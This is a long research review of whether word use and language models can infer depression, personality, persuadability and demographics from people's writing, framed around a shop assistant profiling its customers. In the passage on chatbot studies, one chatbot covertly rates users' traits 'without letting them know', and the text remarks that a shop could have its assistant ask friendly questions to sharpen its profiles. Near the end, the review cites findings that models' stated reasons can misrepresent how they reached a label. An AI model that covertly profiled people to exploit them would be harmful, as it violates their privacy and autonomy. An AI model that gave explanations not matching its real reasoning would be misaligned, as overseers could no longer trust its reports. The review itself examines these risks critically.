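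Several things could explain the missing "I" effect. Romanian speakers, like Spanish ones, usually leave out the subject pronoun. Everybody was also talking about something pleasant, and Tuck and colleagues found no effect in English under that condition either. The patients were older than the healthy group, with a median age of 54 against 35, and had four fewer years of education. The patients also used far more auxiliary verbs, 7.9% of words against 4.7%, but this may reflect the interview rather than the illness. The interviewers sometimes rephrased the question for patients, asking what they had enjoyed before they became ill. People would tend to answer that in the past tense, and the common Romanian past tense needs an auxiliary.

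### "Always", "never" and "completely"

Therapists have long associated depression with all-or-nothing thinking. *In an Absolute State* (Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone, 2018) looked for it by counting 19 "absolutist" words, which express totality without nuance, in posts by more than 6,400 members of 63 internet forums. Some of these words, such as "never", "nothing" and "must", are function words, while others, such as "completely" and "totally", are ordinary adverbs. The researchers subtracted common false hits such as "not completely" and "hello everyone".

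| Forum group | Absolutist words |
|---|---|
| General topics, asthma, diabetes and cancer | 0.97% |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 1.13% |
| Schizophrenia | 1.14% |
| Recovery from depression or suicidal thoughts | 1.31% |
| Anxiety | 1.45% |
| Depression | 1.45% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 1.80% |

Unhappiness alone does not easily explain the pattern. Members of cancer forums, who have many reasons to be unhappy, used no more absolutist words than people discussing general topics. Members of the recovery forums used many positive emotion words but still had a raised rate of absolutist words. This led Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone to suggest that absolutist thinking might persist between episodes and make people prone to relapse.

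The reported difference between the depression and control forums is very large, at 3.14 standard deviations, but that figure comes from a statistical model of members within forums and doesn't describe how far apart individual members are. The average rates of absolutist words differed by 0.48 percentage points, or one extra word in about 200. The standard deviation among members was 0.85 points in the control forums and 1.0 in the depression forums, so the gap is only about half a standard deviation. A random member of a depression forum would use more of these words than a random control member roughly 64 times in 100. Also, nobody checked the members' diagnoses.

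Bauer, Gerczuk and colleagues (2026), in *Absolutist word usage in spoken language as a marker of depression*, asked 144 German speakers to record how they felt three times a day for two weeks. Absolutist words made up 2.12% of the speech of people with diagnosed depression and 1.60% of that of people who had never been depressed, a gap of just over half a standard deviation. People with mild symptoms used them at a similar rate (2.03%) to those with the diagnosis. The most frequent word on the German list, *ganz*, can mean "whole" but also "quite", so some of the words counted weren't absolutist.

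Following the same people over time gave mixed results. In recordings with a negative tone, people used more absolutist words when their mood was *less* depressed, but heavier use predicted a more depressed mood 12 to 24 hours later. Over the whole two weeks, absolutist words did not improve predictions of people's symptoms after accounting for how severe the symptoms were at the start.

### Screening 10,000 customers

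Suppose a shop has 10,000 customers, the 1,000 with the most severe symptoms count as depressed, and the assistant flags the 1,000 who use "I" most. If use of "I" were unrelated to depression, about 100 of the flagged customers would still be depressed. How many more would be depressed if the correlation were .10?

If both quantities follow the bell curve jointly, the share of customers in the top tenth on both is approximately

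0.01 + 0.0308 × (r + 0.82r²)

The 0.01 is the overlap expected by chance, a tenth of a tenth. The rest is the overlap due to the correlation. (The top tenth begins 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. The squared height of the bell curve there is 0.0308, and half the square of 1.28 is 0.82.) At r = .10, the total is 0.0133, or 133 customers.

So about 13 in every 100 flagged customers are depressed, compared with 10 in 100 by chance. The assistant finds 133 of the 1,000 depressed customers, misses the other 867 and wrongly flags 867 people who aren't depressed. The higher estimates improve this only modestly:

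| Estimate | r | Depressed people per 100 flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No connection | 0 | 10 |
| Tackman and colleagues | .10 | 13 |
| Edwards and Holtzman | .13 | 14 |
| Tølbøll | .19 | 17 |
| Stade and colleagues (depression and anxiety combined) | .23 | 18 |

The share of flagged customers who have depressive symptoms depends more on how common those symptoms are than on pronoun use. Tuck and colleagues cite a survey in which 18.5% of American adults had depressive symptoms in the past two weeks. By that definition, if pronoun use and symptoms correlate at r = .10, about 23 in 100 flagged customers would have symptoms, compared with 18 or 19 in 100 chosen at random. Using all of a person's words helps. In Stade and colleagues' interviews, the full set of language features accounted for 14% of the variance in shared distress, compared with about 5% for "I" alone.

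These estimates overstate how well the shop could do, because they assume that it has enough text to measure each customer's rate properly and that correlations found in personal writing also hold in messages about coats.

### A crisis that will pass

A person with no disorder can still go through a crisis that leaves them vulnerable for a few months. Such a crisis might be easier to detect than a disorder, because a program can compare the person's messages with their own earlier ones instead of with those of strangers, who have different habits.

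Seraj, Pennebaker and Blackburn (2021) analyzed posts on Reddit, a discussion site, in *Evidence of an impending breakup may exist in everyday conversation*. They found that the language of people who went through a break-up changed subtly in the preceding weeks and months, which they say was before anyone had consciously decided to end the relationship. The team also found similar patterns around divorces and weaker ones around upheavals unrelated to relationships, according to UT Austin's *use of pronouns may show signs of an impeding breakup* (2021).

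The posts don't fully support the claim about conscious decisions, because they show when users wrote about a break-up, not when they first thought of one. Studying only known break-ups also doesn't reveal how many people have the same change in language and stay together. A shop would need that number, because it sees the change before it knows whether a break-up will follow.

Other function words may shift around suicidal episodes. *Psychosocial dynamics of suicidality and nonsuicidal self-injury* reports that "he", "she" and similar pronouns were less frequent in the week before an episode than one or two weeks earlier, and remained less frequent for three weeks afterwards. This might reflect withdrawal from other people, but the analysis covered several word categories and most didn't change significantly.

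People in a crisis often say nothing about it in public. In *Inspecting Vulnerability to Depression From Social Media Affect*, 77 users of the Chinese platform Weibo told researchers they had been through a stressful event, and only about 10% had mentioned it in a post. A grammatical signal would be most useful to a profiler in such cases, because the content of the posts doesn't reveal the crisis. But to detect such a signal, an assistant would need a long record of a customer's messages, which it wouldn't have for a new customer.

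### Are these people easier to persuade?

The vulnerability that matters to a shop is being easy to persuade, and very little direct evidence links that to function words. A link between "I" and distress doesn't establish that people who say "I" a lot are easier to persuade, and neither Tackman and colleagues nor Stade and colleagues tried to persuade anyone.

*Winning Arguments* (2016) is the closest test. It analyzes a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, explain their reasons and invite others to change their view. The researchers used only posts that at least ten people had challenged, so that they wouldn't count users as stubborn merely because nobody had argued with them. They compared the posts of users who changed their minds with those of users who didn't, using 10,743 posts to find differences and another 1,529 to check predictions.

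People whose posts contained more first-person singular pronouns were more likely to change their minds later, while those who used "we" and "us" more were less likely to. Other features of the posts suggest that distress wasn't what made the first group easier to persuade. The people who changed their minds wrote more calmly, used happier words and chose words that convey more control. The researchers propose that writing "I think" affirms the self, which earlier experiments had linked to open-mindedness, whereas "we" spreads responsibility for a view across a group.

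The absolutist words "nothing", "ever" and "certain" were among the strongest signs of a resistant view. If depressed people use both "I" and absolutist words more often, their use of "I" would mark them as easier to persuade, while their absolutist words would mark them as harder to persuade.

The signals were also weak. In a pilot test, people who read two posts and guessed which writer was open to persuasion were right half the time, no better than chance. A program using stylistic features beat random guessing but didn't significantly beat one using only the post's length. A program using all the words did better, though its scores were still low. The people who wrote the posts had also asked strangers to argue with them, so their situation was very different from that of a customer facing a midnight deadline.

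Even if depression made people easier to persuade, their use of "I" would reveal little about how persuadable they were. Suppose, for illustration, that depression correlated .30 with persuadability, and that "I" was related to persuadability only through depression. Given the .10 correlation between "I" and depression, the correlation between "I" and persuadability would be .10 × .30 = .03. An assistant that guessed from customers' use of "I" whether each was more persuadable than the median would be right about 510 times in 1,000, compared with 500 by chance.

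## How accurately language models infer traits from what people write

A language model can draw on everything in a customer's messages, from the complaint about the sleeves to the apology at the end. Researchers test such inferences much as they test word rates, by correlating the model's score for each trait with the writer's questionnaire score. The studies differ mainly in what people were writing or talking about, which greatly affects accuracy. Most of the research uses text in which people describe themselves, while the shop has ordinary requests for help.

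### Facebook posts

Peters and Matz (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the Facebook posts of 1,000 adults who had taken a 100-question Big Five test. The posts were each person's 200 most recent status updates, about 3,400 words per person. The zero-shot prompt asked for a rating from 1 to 5 on each trait without giving any examples.

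On average, the ratings correlated .29 with people's own scores (.27 for GPT-3.5 and .31 for GPT-4), enough to place about 59% of people on the correct side of the median. GPT-4's correlations were similar across traits, ranging from .26 for conscientiousness to .33 for openness. In earlier research, programs trained specifically to predict personality from Facebook posts averaged .37, but they had to be trained on a large set of completed questionnaires, whereas GPT-4 needed only a few sentences of instructions. More posts improved the inferences, though most of the correlations were close to their peak well before the 200th post.

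### Streams of thought and interviews

Two later projects used speech in which people talked at length about their lives, and they reached nearly opposite conclusions.

Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, had seven commercial models score the personalities of more than 160 people from their spontaneous streams of thought and daily video diaries. They report that agreement between these scores and self-ratings met or exceeded established benchmarks, such as how well self-ratings agree with ratings by people who know the person. Averaging the models' scores gave the best agreement. The scores also predicted daily behaviour and mental health outcomes.

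The University of Michigan's press release *Say what's on your mind* suggests that AI may understand a person better than close friends and family do. It later notes that the study didn't test AI against the judgements of friends or family, so the benchmarks for friends and family seem to come from other research on different people and text.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations*, tested four models, including GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini, on interviews with 555 American adults about recent experiences, many of them stressful. The interviews averaged nearly 3,000 words, and 518 of the people had complete personality scores. The highest correlation between a model's scores and people's own on any Big Five trait was .25, for conscientiousness, and one model's scores for extraversion and neuroticism correlated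 negatively with people's own. When the researchers ran GPT-4.1 mini three times on the same interviews, it gave nearly the same trait scores each time, which shows that consistent scores can still be inaccurate.

Researchers disagree partly about what counts as good accuracy. Peters and Matz call an average correlation of .29 reasonably high accuracy, while Zhu and colleagues call correlations of up to .27 weak. If friends' ratings also correlate only about .30 with self-ratings, a model can be as accurate as friends and still misjudge many people.

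But the studies also differ in ways that could change the results:

- **Subject matter.** An interview about one hard week reveals a state as well as a trait. Zhu and colleagues describe a participant who had just had a week full of recruitment events and time with friends. The model rated this person's extraversion at 4.5 out of 5, but the person's own score was 2.0. Diaries from several days are less likely to mislead in this way.
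- **Deleted words.** Before scoring, the team removed English stop words, a list of very common words that includes most function words. The list includes "not", so "I am not lazy" becomes "lazy".
- **Number of models.** Averaging several models, as Wright and colleagues did, cancels out some of the errors peculiar to each one.
- **Questionnaire length.** The interview study measured each trait with only two statements, which adds random error.

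The short questionnaire probably explains little of the gap. Random error in a questionnaire limits any correlation with it to the square root of its reliability. Assuming a reliability of .70, the limit would be .84, and a correlation of .25 would rise only to .30 (.25 / .84) with an error-free questionnaire. The deleted words don't seem to be the main reason either. In a follow-up, *Personality Inference from Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 mini received the interviews in conversational form, with the interviewer's questions left in, and its scores were still weak and inconsistent.

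The same follow-up got much better results by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mini, which means training it further on labelled examples of the task. It used 80% of the interviews for training and the other 20%, from about 104 people, for testing. In the better of two runs, the model's scores correlated .72 with conscientiousness and .63 with agreeableness.

These figures are so much higher than the others that a second explanation needs to be ruled out. The interviews came from five studies, of firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, people recovering from injury or trauma, first-year students and other adults. If these groups differ in their average scores, a model could do well by recognising that a speaker is a firefighter and predicting a typical firefighter's score. The test on the remaining 20% doesn't rule this out, because all five groups appear in the pooled data. Testing the model on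 a sixth group would rule it out.

### Talking to a chatbot

Unlike a program reading old Facebook posts, a chatbot can ask questions. *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (Peters, Cerf and Matz, 2024) measured how much this helps. The researchers had 566 Americans exchange 15 messages each with a chatbot based on GPT-4 and then fill in a 60-question personality test. They randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the chatbot, each with different instructions. GPT-4 then rated everyone's personality from the transcripts.

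| Chatbot's instructions | Average correlation with self-ratings | Correct side of the median |
|---|---|---|
| Get to know the user and rate their Big Five traits without letting them know | .443 | 65% |
| Get to know the user, as if meeting for the first time | .218 | 57% |
| Be a helpful assistant | .117 | 54% |

The same model rated all the transcripts, so the difference comes from what people revealed. With the plain assistant, the correlations for individual traits ranged from about zero to .21, and the average was close to the .11 that nine function-word categories give together. It made no significant difference whether the researchers told people to have a natural conversation or to use the chatbot as they normally would.

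The people the chatbot was secretly assessing didn't seem to mind its questions. They rated their conversations about as natural, pleasant and engaging as the getting-acquainted ones. The plain assistant got lower ratings on most points, but not on the quality of its answers. A shop that wanted better profiles could therefore have its assistant ask a few friendly questions, and customers might like the assistant more.

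Asking open questions also works fairly well. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) had 33 people hold 20 short conversations each with Gemini 2.5 Flash, on questions such as where they would like to travel and why. A model then scored each person's 20 transcripts together. Its scores correlated with results from a 50-question test at between .38 for agreeableness and .58 for extraversion. These estimates are imprecise because the sample was so small. The correlation for neuroticism was .44, for example, but plausible values range from about .11 to .68.

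Language models can infer personality from answers to questions about other subjects. *The Effect of Prompt Construct Relevance* (Li, 2026) used transcripts of 133 people's conversations with a chatbot about their vocational interests. Language models and older, purpose-built prediction programs scored the transcripts for personality and intellect. These scores agreed with self-ratings about as well as scores based on questions designed to reveal those traits, and in some cases better. Language models could also infer emotional intelligence from the same conversations, and did so better than the older programs.

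This means a chat about one subject can reveal other things about a person. But people explaining what work they would enjoy are describing themselves, so the plain-assistant result is a better guide to how much someone reveals by asking a question such as whether a coat comes in grey.

### Real ChatGPT histories

In *ChatGPT 4 and personality prediction*, Eslami, Cheetham and Valizadeh studied months of real use, which is far more than an experiment with fifteen messages. They had 36 people use ChatGPT-4 for 12 weeks and then asked it to infer their traits from what they had typed. Only neuroticism correlated significantly with self-ratings (.40). Correlations for the other four traits ranged from .03 to .20. Even the neuroticism result is fragile, because testing five traits makes it more likely that at least one will be significant by chance.

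*Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* (Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey, 2026) is a much larger study of personality in real chat histories. It covers 62,090 ChatGPT chats from 668 people, an average of 93 each. The participants lived in the United States and the United Kingdom and took a standard personality test, according to Desmarais's Euronews article, *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*.

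The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model that Facebook released in 2019, to sort people into one of three levels on each trait, rather than using ChatGPT to rate them. They found that the classifier's accuracy was better than random "in multiple cases", which implies that in others it wasn't. Their main example is extraversion, where its accuracy was 44% better than the baseline in chats about relationships and personal reflection.

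That figure is easy to misread as 44 percentage points. It is a ratio, so for every 100 people the baseline method gets right, the classifier gets 144 right. If the three levels are equally common, guessing is right 33.3% of the time, and an accuracy 44% better than that is

33.3% × 1.44 = 48%

If the three levels of extraversion are equally common, always choosing the same level is right 33% of the time. A classifier that improves on this baseline by 44% is right 48% of the time, so it is still wrong slightly more often than right. If one level is more common than the others, the baseline is higher, and so is the classifier's accuracy. Desmarais gives 61% as the highest accuracy for any trait, so the baseline for extraversion was at most 42% (61 / 1.44), and the classifier's accuracy was between 48% and 61%.

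With three levels, 48% accuracy is better than it sounds. If scores follow a bell curve and each level holds a third of the people, reaching 48% requires a correlation of about .47. Under the same assumptions, the plain assistant's correlation of .117 would put about 37% of people at the correct level, the .29 from Facebook posts 42%, and the .443 from the chatbot that was secretly assessing people 47%. Real chats on the most revealing subjects may therefore contain about as much information on extraversion as a conversation designed to bring it out.

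However, this result is the best of many comparisons, because the researchers tested five traits across different kinds of chat. Results selected this way tend to be weaker when a study is repeated. Much of what people type into ChatGPT is also not about their relationships.

The topic of a conversation also affects what it reveals about other traits. Religious conversations are informative about conscientiousness, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Your ChatGPT conversations may expose your personality, researchers warn* (2026). Conversations about relationships would naturally reveal extraversion, since a person who asks how to word an invitation to thirty guests has already described part of their social life. Questions about coats are probably less revealing, but a general-purpose chatbot, unlike most shops' chatbots, receives both kinds of question from the same person.

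News reports disagree about which traits were easiest to infer. Desmarais names agreeableness and emotional stability, with conscientiousness the hardest, while RBC-Ukraine names extraversion and neuroticism. Both could be right if one ranks the traits by raw accuracy and the other by improvement over the baseline. For example, if 55% of people were at the middle level of agreeableness, a program that assigned everyone that level would be 55% accurate without analyzing anyone's writing.

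According to both reports, longer chat histories improved the inferences, and the danger lies in large-scale use. Desmarais writes that the researchers consider the risk to individuals quite small but see "major risks at large scale", such as disinformation campaigns. RBC-Ukraine claims that a chat history is enough for "an accurate psychological profile", but the highest accuracy was 61%, which doesn't support that claim.

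RoBERTa is very small by current standards and can read only a few hundred words at a time, so a larger model might find more in the same histories. But the classifier was trained on questionnaire answers from hundreds of people, which a shop would have to collect first. The study measures how much the histories reveal to someone who has collected such answers, not what ChatGPT infers during a conversation.

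### Gender, age and country

Facts about a person's background are easier to infer than personality. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people directly stated details such as their age, gender, religion or ethnicity, then asked Llama 3.3, a model anyone can download, to infer each person's gender, age group and country from the rest.

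The results are F1 scores, which combine how often the model is right when it assigns someone to a group and what share of the group's members it finds. A perfect score is 1.

| Characteristic | Always choosing the most common answer | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Country | .26 | .86 |
| Gender | .52 | .76 |
| Age group | .23 | .51 |

For most people whose gender or country the model inferred correctly, the first 5 to 10% of their history was enough. Inferring age correctly required much more of the history.

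Accuracy varied widely between groups. Llama 3.3 correctly identified 89% of the men but only 50% of the women, and it misclassified most of the other women as men. It did not correctly identify the age group of any of the 59 people aged 45 or over. Zaman and Garimella examined 600 of the model's explanations and found recurring stereotypes. The model took technical questions as a sign that the writer was a man, fluent English as a sign that they were American, and an interest in current technology as a sign that they were young. It could therefore misjudge both the gender and the age of a 50-year-old woman who asks for help with Linux.

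Similar problems affect inferred personality. In the Facebook study, women rated themselves higher than men did on agreeableness and neuroticism. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated women higher than men on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, but their neuroticism ratings showed no gender difference. The models' scores were also further from self-ratings for men than for women on conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism.

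Yet the correlations were about equally high among men and among women. Both results can hold because shifting a whole group's ratings up or down by the same amount does not change the correlation within that group. If a model rates every man half a point too low on agreeableness, it can still rank the men perfectly. A shop that sent a soft appeal to everyone rated above 3.5 would leave out men who should have received it, and the correlation within each group would not reveal the mistake.

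The evidence on age is mixed. GPT-3.5 made larger errors when inferring older people's openness and conscientiousness but smaller ones when inferring their agreeableness, while GPT-4's errors didn't differ significantly by age. In the live conversations, Peters and colleagues found few differences by age, gender, race, education or income, but their groups were small and they call the analysis preliminary. Wright and colleagues didn't test for such differences.

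### Depression and other mental states

Programs detect depression in text better than they detect personality, at least in published studies. *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning* (Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 50 independent studies of speech and writing. On average, the programs were 80% accurate and identified 76% of the depressed people.

Accuracy can overstate how well a program performs when one group is larger than the other. In a sample where 80% of people are healthy, a program that labels everyone healthy is 80% accurate but identifies none of the depressed people. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the percentage of depressed people and the percentage of healthy people classified correctly, so the same program would score 50%. Balanced accuracy averaged 71% across the 16 studies that reported it.

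Some studies also use doubtful labels. Zhang, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Text-Based Depression Estimation Using Machine Learning With Standard Labels*, argue that weak depression labels have made most earlier reviews less reliable, and they review only studies with standard labels. A program that learns to separate posts on a depression forum from posts on a cookery forum, for example, may have learned only to recognize the forum's topic.

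The strongest result from chat comes from *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (Tieleman, Bell and colleagues, 2026). The researchers all work for Slingshot AI, which offers a mental-health chatbot called Ash. They used conversations from people's first week with Ash. Before the first conversation, these people had completed the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 3.5, a downloadable model, and tested it on 422 people whose data it had not seen.

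The model's estimates correlated .67 with the questionnaire scores and were off by about four points on average. When one person scored 10 or higher, the usual threshold for depression, and another scored below 10, the model gave the first person a higher estimate 88% of the time. Earlier studies that matched questionnaires to Facebook posts or text messages found correlations between .29 and .39.

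But people come to Ash to talk about their mood, sleep and daily functioning, which the questionnaire also covers, so the model relies largely on descriptions of symptoms. And 80% of the people in the test scored at or above the threshold of 10, so nearly everyone the model flagged was likely to be depressed anyway. It flagged 92% of the people at or above the threshold and 36% of those below it. It put only one of the 29 people with minimal symptoms in the correct category.

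If 1,000 of a shop's 10,000 customers were depressed, the model would, at these error rates, flag 920 of those 1,000 and 3,240 of the other 9,000. Only 22 of every 100 flagged customers would be depressed, compared with 91 of every 100 flagged users of Ash. The real figure for the shop would probably be lower, because customers seldom tell a shop about their sleep.

Such a model can also learn from the words of someone other than the person it is assessing. Tieleman and colleagues cite research by Burdisso and colleagues on a widely used set of depression interviews, which found that many models were accurate because they relied on the interviewer's scripted questions, not the answers. In a chat, a model could similarly rely on the assistant's sympathetic replies.

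Results also do not carry over reliably from one group to another. Rai and colleagues, who found no link between "I" and depression among Black Facebook users, also trained a model on the posts of White users. Tieleman and colleagues report that its predictions correlated .39 with depression scores among White people and .13 among Black people. Testing the model only on the larger group would not reveal this difference.

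There is less research on other mental states. In *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?*, Wang, Li and colleagues surveyed 168 people and analysed 19,930 messages from their ChatGPT histories. They link attachment anxiety, a tendency to worry about being rejected by people one is close to, with differences in the language people use with ChatGPT. These are differences between groups, so they don't show how well a model could identify an anxious individual. Wright and colleagues' personality scores predicted whether people had received a mental health diagnosis or sought treatment.

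### Checking a model against a questionnaire

Nearly all of these results measure how closely the inferred traits match people's self-reports. Matšenas and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the test circular, because nobody can observe true personality directly.

Peters and Matz also had ratings from Facebook friends for 68 of their participants, which offer a second check on the models' accuracy. The friends' ratings correlated .30 on average with self-ratings and .28 with GPT-4's ratings, so GPT-4 agreed with the friends about as well as the participants did. For conscientiousness, the models and the friends agreed with each other more closely than either agreed with the participants' self-ratings. The friends and the models may have noticed something that people don't admit about themselves, or they may have relied on the same misleading cues, such as tidy, sober posts, but 68 people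 are too few to tell which.

Asking people whether a profile fits them is a weaker check, because people can evidently accept two rather different descriptions of themselves. Participants in the Gemini study rated both the chatbot's profile and the questionnaire's profile about 4 out of 5 for accuracy, although the two correlated only moderately. Asking the model how sure it is may not help much either. Matšenas and colleagues cite research by Piastra and Catellani in which ChatGPT-4's stated confidence matched its accuracy poorly.

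Depression questionnaires can also be wrong. Tieleman and colleagues had a language model compare people's PHQ-9 scores with their conversations, and it found direct contradictions in 10% of all cases and in a third of cases where people reported minimal symptoms. Some people also gave the same answer to all nine questions, which can be a sign of carelessness. The company's model may be somewhat better than its scores suggest, though this depends on whether the language model correctly identified errors in the questionnaires.

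Predicting what people do, as Wright and colleagues did with daily behaviour, avoids part of the problem. A shop could do this easily. If it can record which customers buy after an urgent message, it doesn't need to know whether they are truly neurotic.

### Newer models

Most of the models in this research were old by the end of 2026. The Facebook and live-chat results come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Cögendez and colleagues used a model from 2019. Even recent publications often test older systems. In November 2026, researchers in Mainz published a study in which six chatbots and ten people judged personality from written self-descriptions. The models included ChatGPT-4o, Llama 3 and Gemini 2.5. *Chatbots with personality?*, from Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz, reports that the chatbots tended to rate the human writers higher on openness and self-esteem than the human judges did.

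*From Empathy to Personalized Empathy* (2026) compared how GPT-5.4 and two versions of DeepSeek-v4 labelled user profiles as low, medium or high on each Big Five trait. The models mostly agreed, and none chose "low" where another chose "high". But their agreement doesn't show that the labels were accurate, because models trained on similar text could share the same stereotypes. The study didn't check the labels against real people's personality scores.

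Newer models have not always inferred traits more accurately. GPT-4 did slightly better than GPT-3.5 on all five traits in the Facebook study, though no single difference was statistically significant. In the interview study, the older GPT-4.1 mini produced the highest correlation, ahead of GPT-5 mini. Both are small models, so the strongest current ones may do better, particularly with long histories. Their accuracy would still depend on what people reveal. GPT-4's correlation was nearly four times as high when the chatbot had asked people about themselves as when it had only answered their questions.

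## Whether models read function words or subject matter

GPT-4's personality ratings from Facebook posts correlated .31 with people's own scores, but that correlation doesn't show which words the ratings depended on. Two shopping assistants could each be right 60 times in 100 about whether a customer is more anxious than most, even if one responds to how often customers write "I" and the other to words such as "worried" and "funeral". Customers could hide their anxiety from the second assistant by writing only about coats, but they would find it much harder to hide it from the first.

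To tell whether a model's anxiety ratings respond to the word "I" or to sad subjects, researchers have to change the text and see whether the ratings change too. A correlation between the ratings and the use of "I" can't distinguish the two, because people say "I" more when they write about sad events. A model that responded only to sad subjects would therefore also give higher anxiety ratings to texts full of "I".

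### What masking can establish

Masking replaces chosen words with blanks. If a researcher masks the content words and the model's ratings stay just as accurate, the remaining words contain enough information to produce those ratings. This doesn't prove that the model relied on the remaining words in the full text, where content words such as "funeral" were also available. If accuracy falls, the missing words probably mattered, but the blanks themselves may also have lowered accuracy because the model was trained on ordinary sentences.

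Function words and subject-matter words can also carry the same information. If anxious customers write both "I" and "worried" more often, a model could still do well without one of them. A good test therefore removes each kind of word in turn.

An early attempt shows how easily such a test can mislead. *Psycholinguistic Tripartite Graph Network for Personality Detection* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) combined BERT, an early language model, with a network that linked each person's posts through 15 LIWC categories, to predict Myers-Briggs personality types rather than Big Five traits. Removing the function-word category lowered the average F1 score from 70.86 to 70.44 out of 100, the smallest drop for any category. Removing the emotion category lowered it the most, by 2.26 points. The researchers suggest that function words are only weakly connected to personality.

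But they removed only the function-word category that linked posts, and BERT still received every "I" and "the". Nearly every post contains function words, so linking posts through that category would connect almost all of them and give the network little information. The category also treated "I" and "the" as the same kind of word.

### Three kinds of text, before and after masking

Harbison and Goel (2026), in *LEX-EC*, masked the text itself. They tested five commercial language models: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o3-mini, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model gave writers zero-shot labels of "high" or "low" on the Big Five traits. The texts were of three kinds:

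- 2,468 stream-of-consciousness essays from Pennebaker and King's research, averaging 672 words
- 226 introductions that graduate students posted on the forum of an online course, averaging 89 words
- 164 Facebook statuses, one per person, averaging 17 words

The masking rule kept function words, punctuation, emoji and any word on lists of emotional and cognitive vocabulary. It replaced everything else, including numbers, with underscores, using a single underscore for several masked words in a row. About 70% of the words in the essays remained, and about 60% of those in the introductions and statuses.

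The table shows the correlation between the models' labels and the writers' own questionnaire results, before and after masking.

| Trait | Essays (GPT-5.4-mini) | Introductions (GPT-4o-mini) | Facebook statuses (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .168 → .158 | −.045 → −.035 | −.020 → .066 |
| Conscientiousness | .220 → .121 | −.026 → −.111 | .163 → .088 |
| Extraversion | .187 → .147 | .226 → .062 | .064 → .028 |
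| Agreeableness | .151 → .150 | −.036 → .045 | −.016 → −.027 |
| Neuroticism | .115 → .083 | .024 → .078 | .184 → −.058 |

These correlations are between high-or-low labels, so they convert to accuracy differently from correlations between scores. If half the writers are high on a trait and the model labels half of them high, it labels a share of (1 + r)/2 correctly. Under those conditions, masking lowered the share of correct labels for conscientiousness in the essays from about 61% to 56%.

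In a sample of 2,468 essays, a correlation typically varies by about .02 by chance. The drop for conscientiousness is much larger, so the model's labels for that trait probably depended partly on the masked words. The correlations for agreeableness and openness changed little. The pattern was broadly the same in a smaller set of 226 essays, which all five models labelled under two sets of instructions.

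The introductions gave a clear result only for extraversion. Its correlation was statistically significant in seven of the ten combinations of model and instructions before masking, and in two afterwards. All ten used the same 226 students, so they aren't independent. But the course's icebreaker questions could explain the drop, since they asked about hobbies and students answered by describing their social lives. When one student mentioned playing sports and spending time with friends and family, GPT-4o-mini gave this as its reason for the label "high extraversion".

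The models could infer little about traits from the Facebook statuses even before masking. Only four of the 50 correlations across all models, instructions and traits were significant, and chance alone would produce two or three. Harbison and Goel masked the statuses only for GPT-4o, and none of its correlations stayed significant. Masking left an average of ten words per person, about as many as in a customer's short question.

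Each column of the table comes from a different model, so differences between columns may reflect the model as well as the kind of text. However, Harbison and Goel found that no model was consistently better than the others, and that results varied more systematically with the text and the trait than with the model.

### The emotional words that stayed in

The stable result for agreeableness does not show that the model relies on function words, because the masked essays still contained emotional and cognitive vocabulary, including swearing. In one passage, masking removed "living", "life" and "years" but left "perfect", "happy", "stupid" and "sucks".

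Those remaining words could explain the whole result. In the meta-analysis by Koutsoumpis and colleagues, anger words were twice as strongly related to self-rated agreeableness as any function-word category. A model that ignored pronouns and responded only to "stupid" and "sucks" might therefore have done as well after masking as before.

Another weakness of the essays is that researchers have shared them for years, so the models' training data may include them, perhaps with the personality labels. If a model had partly memorized an essay, blanking out a third of it could interfere with recall, and the drop in accuracy would look like reliance on subject matter. Memorization can't explain the extraversion result, because the students' introductions were private.

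### Asking the model for its reasons

A simpler method is to ask the model why it chose a label. Harbison and Goel had GPT-4o-mini justify its extraversion label for each of the 226 students. In one set of instructions, they asked for a label and a reason. In another, they told the model to judge only by writing style, word choice and language patterns. One person then sorted the reasons into those about language and those that mentioned the student's background or subject matter.

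| | Any reasons | Linguistic reasons only |
|---|---|---|
| Linguistic reason | 113 | 153 |
| Reason that mentions background or subject matter | 113 | 72 |
| Unclear | 0 | 1 |
| Correct labels, out of 226 | 135 | 124 |

The instructions changed the explanations, but nearly a third still mentioned background or subject matter. The labels became slightly less accurate for this model, and across the five models neither set of instructions did consistently better. Labelling every student "low" would have been right 127 times.

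The type of reason also did not indicate whether the label was right. When the model could give any reason, 60% of labels with linguistic reasons were correct, compared with 62% of those with purely topical reasons. Mentions of sports and fitness appeared 14 times among students the model correctly called extraverted and 14 times among those it wrongly did.

Even the rise in linguistic reasons may be smaller than it looks. One explanation in the linguistic group was largely about subject matter, namely that a student's text contained no "social or outgoing language" and focused on academic interests.

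A language model generates an explanation the same way it generates any other text, and the explanation may not describe how the model chose the label. The response form in this study listed the label before the reason, so the model would normally have chosen the label first. Harbison and Goel cite research by Turpin and colleagues, which found that models' explanations can misrepresent why they gave an answer. So if a shop tells its assistant to ignore customers' personal circumstances, explanations that mention only writing style don't show that the assistant followed that instruction.

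### Function words alone

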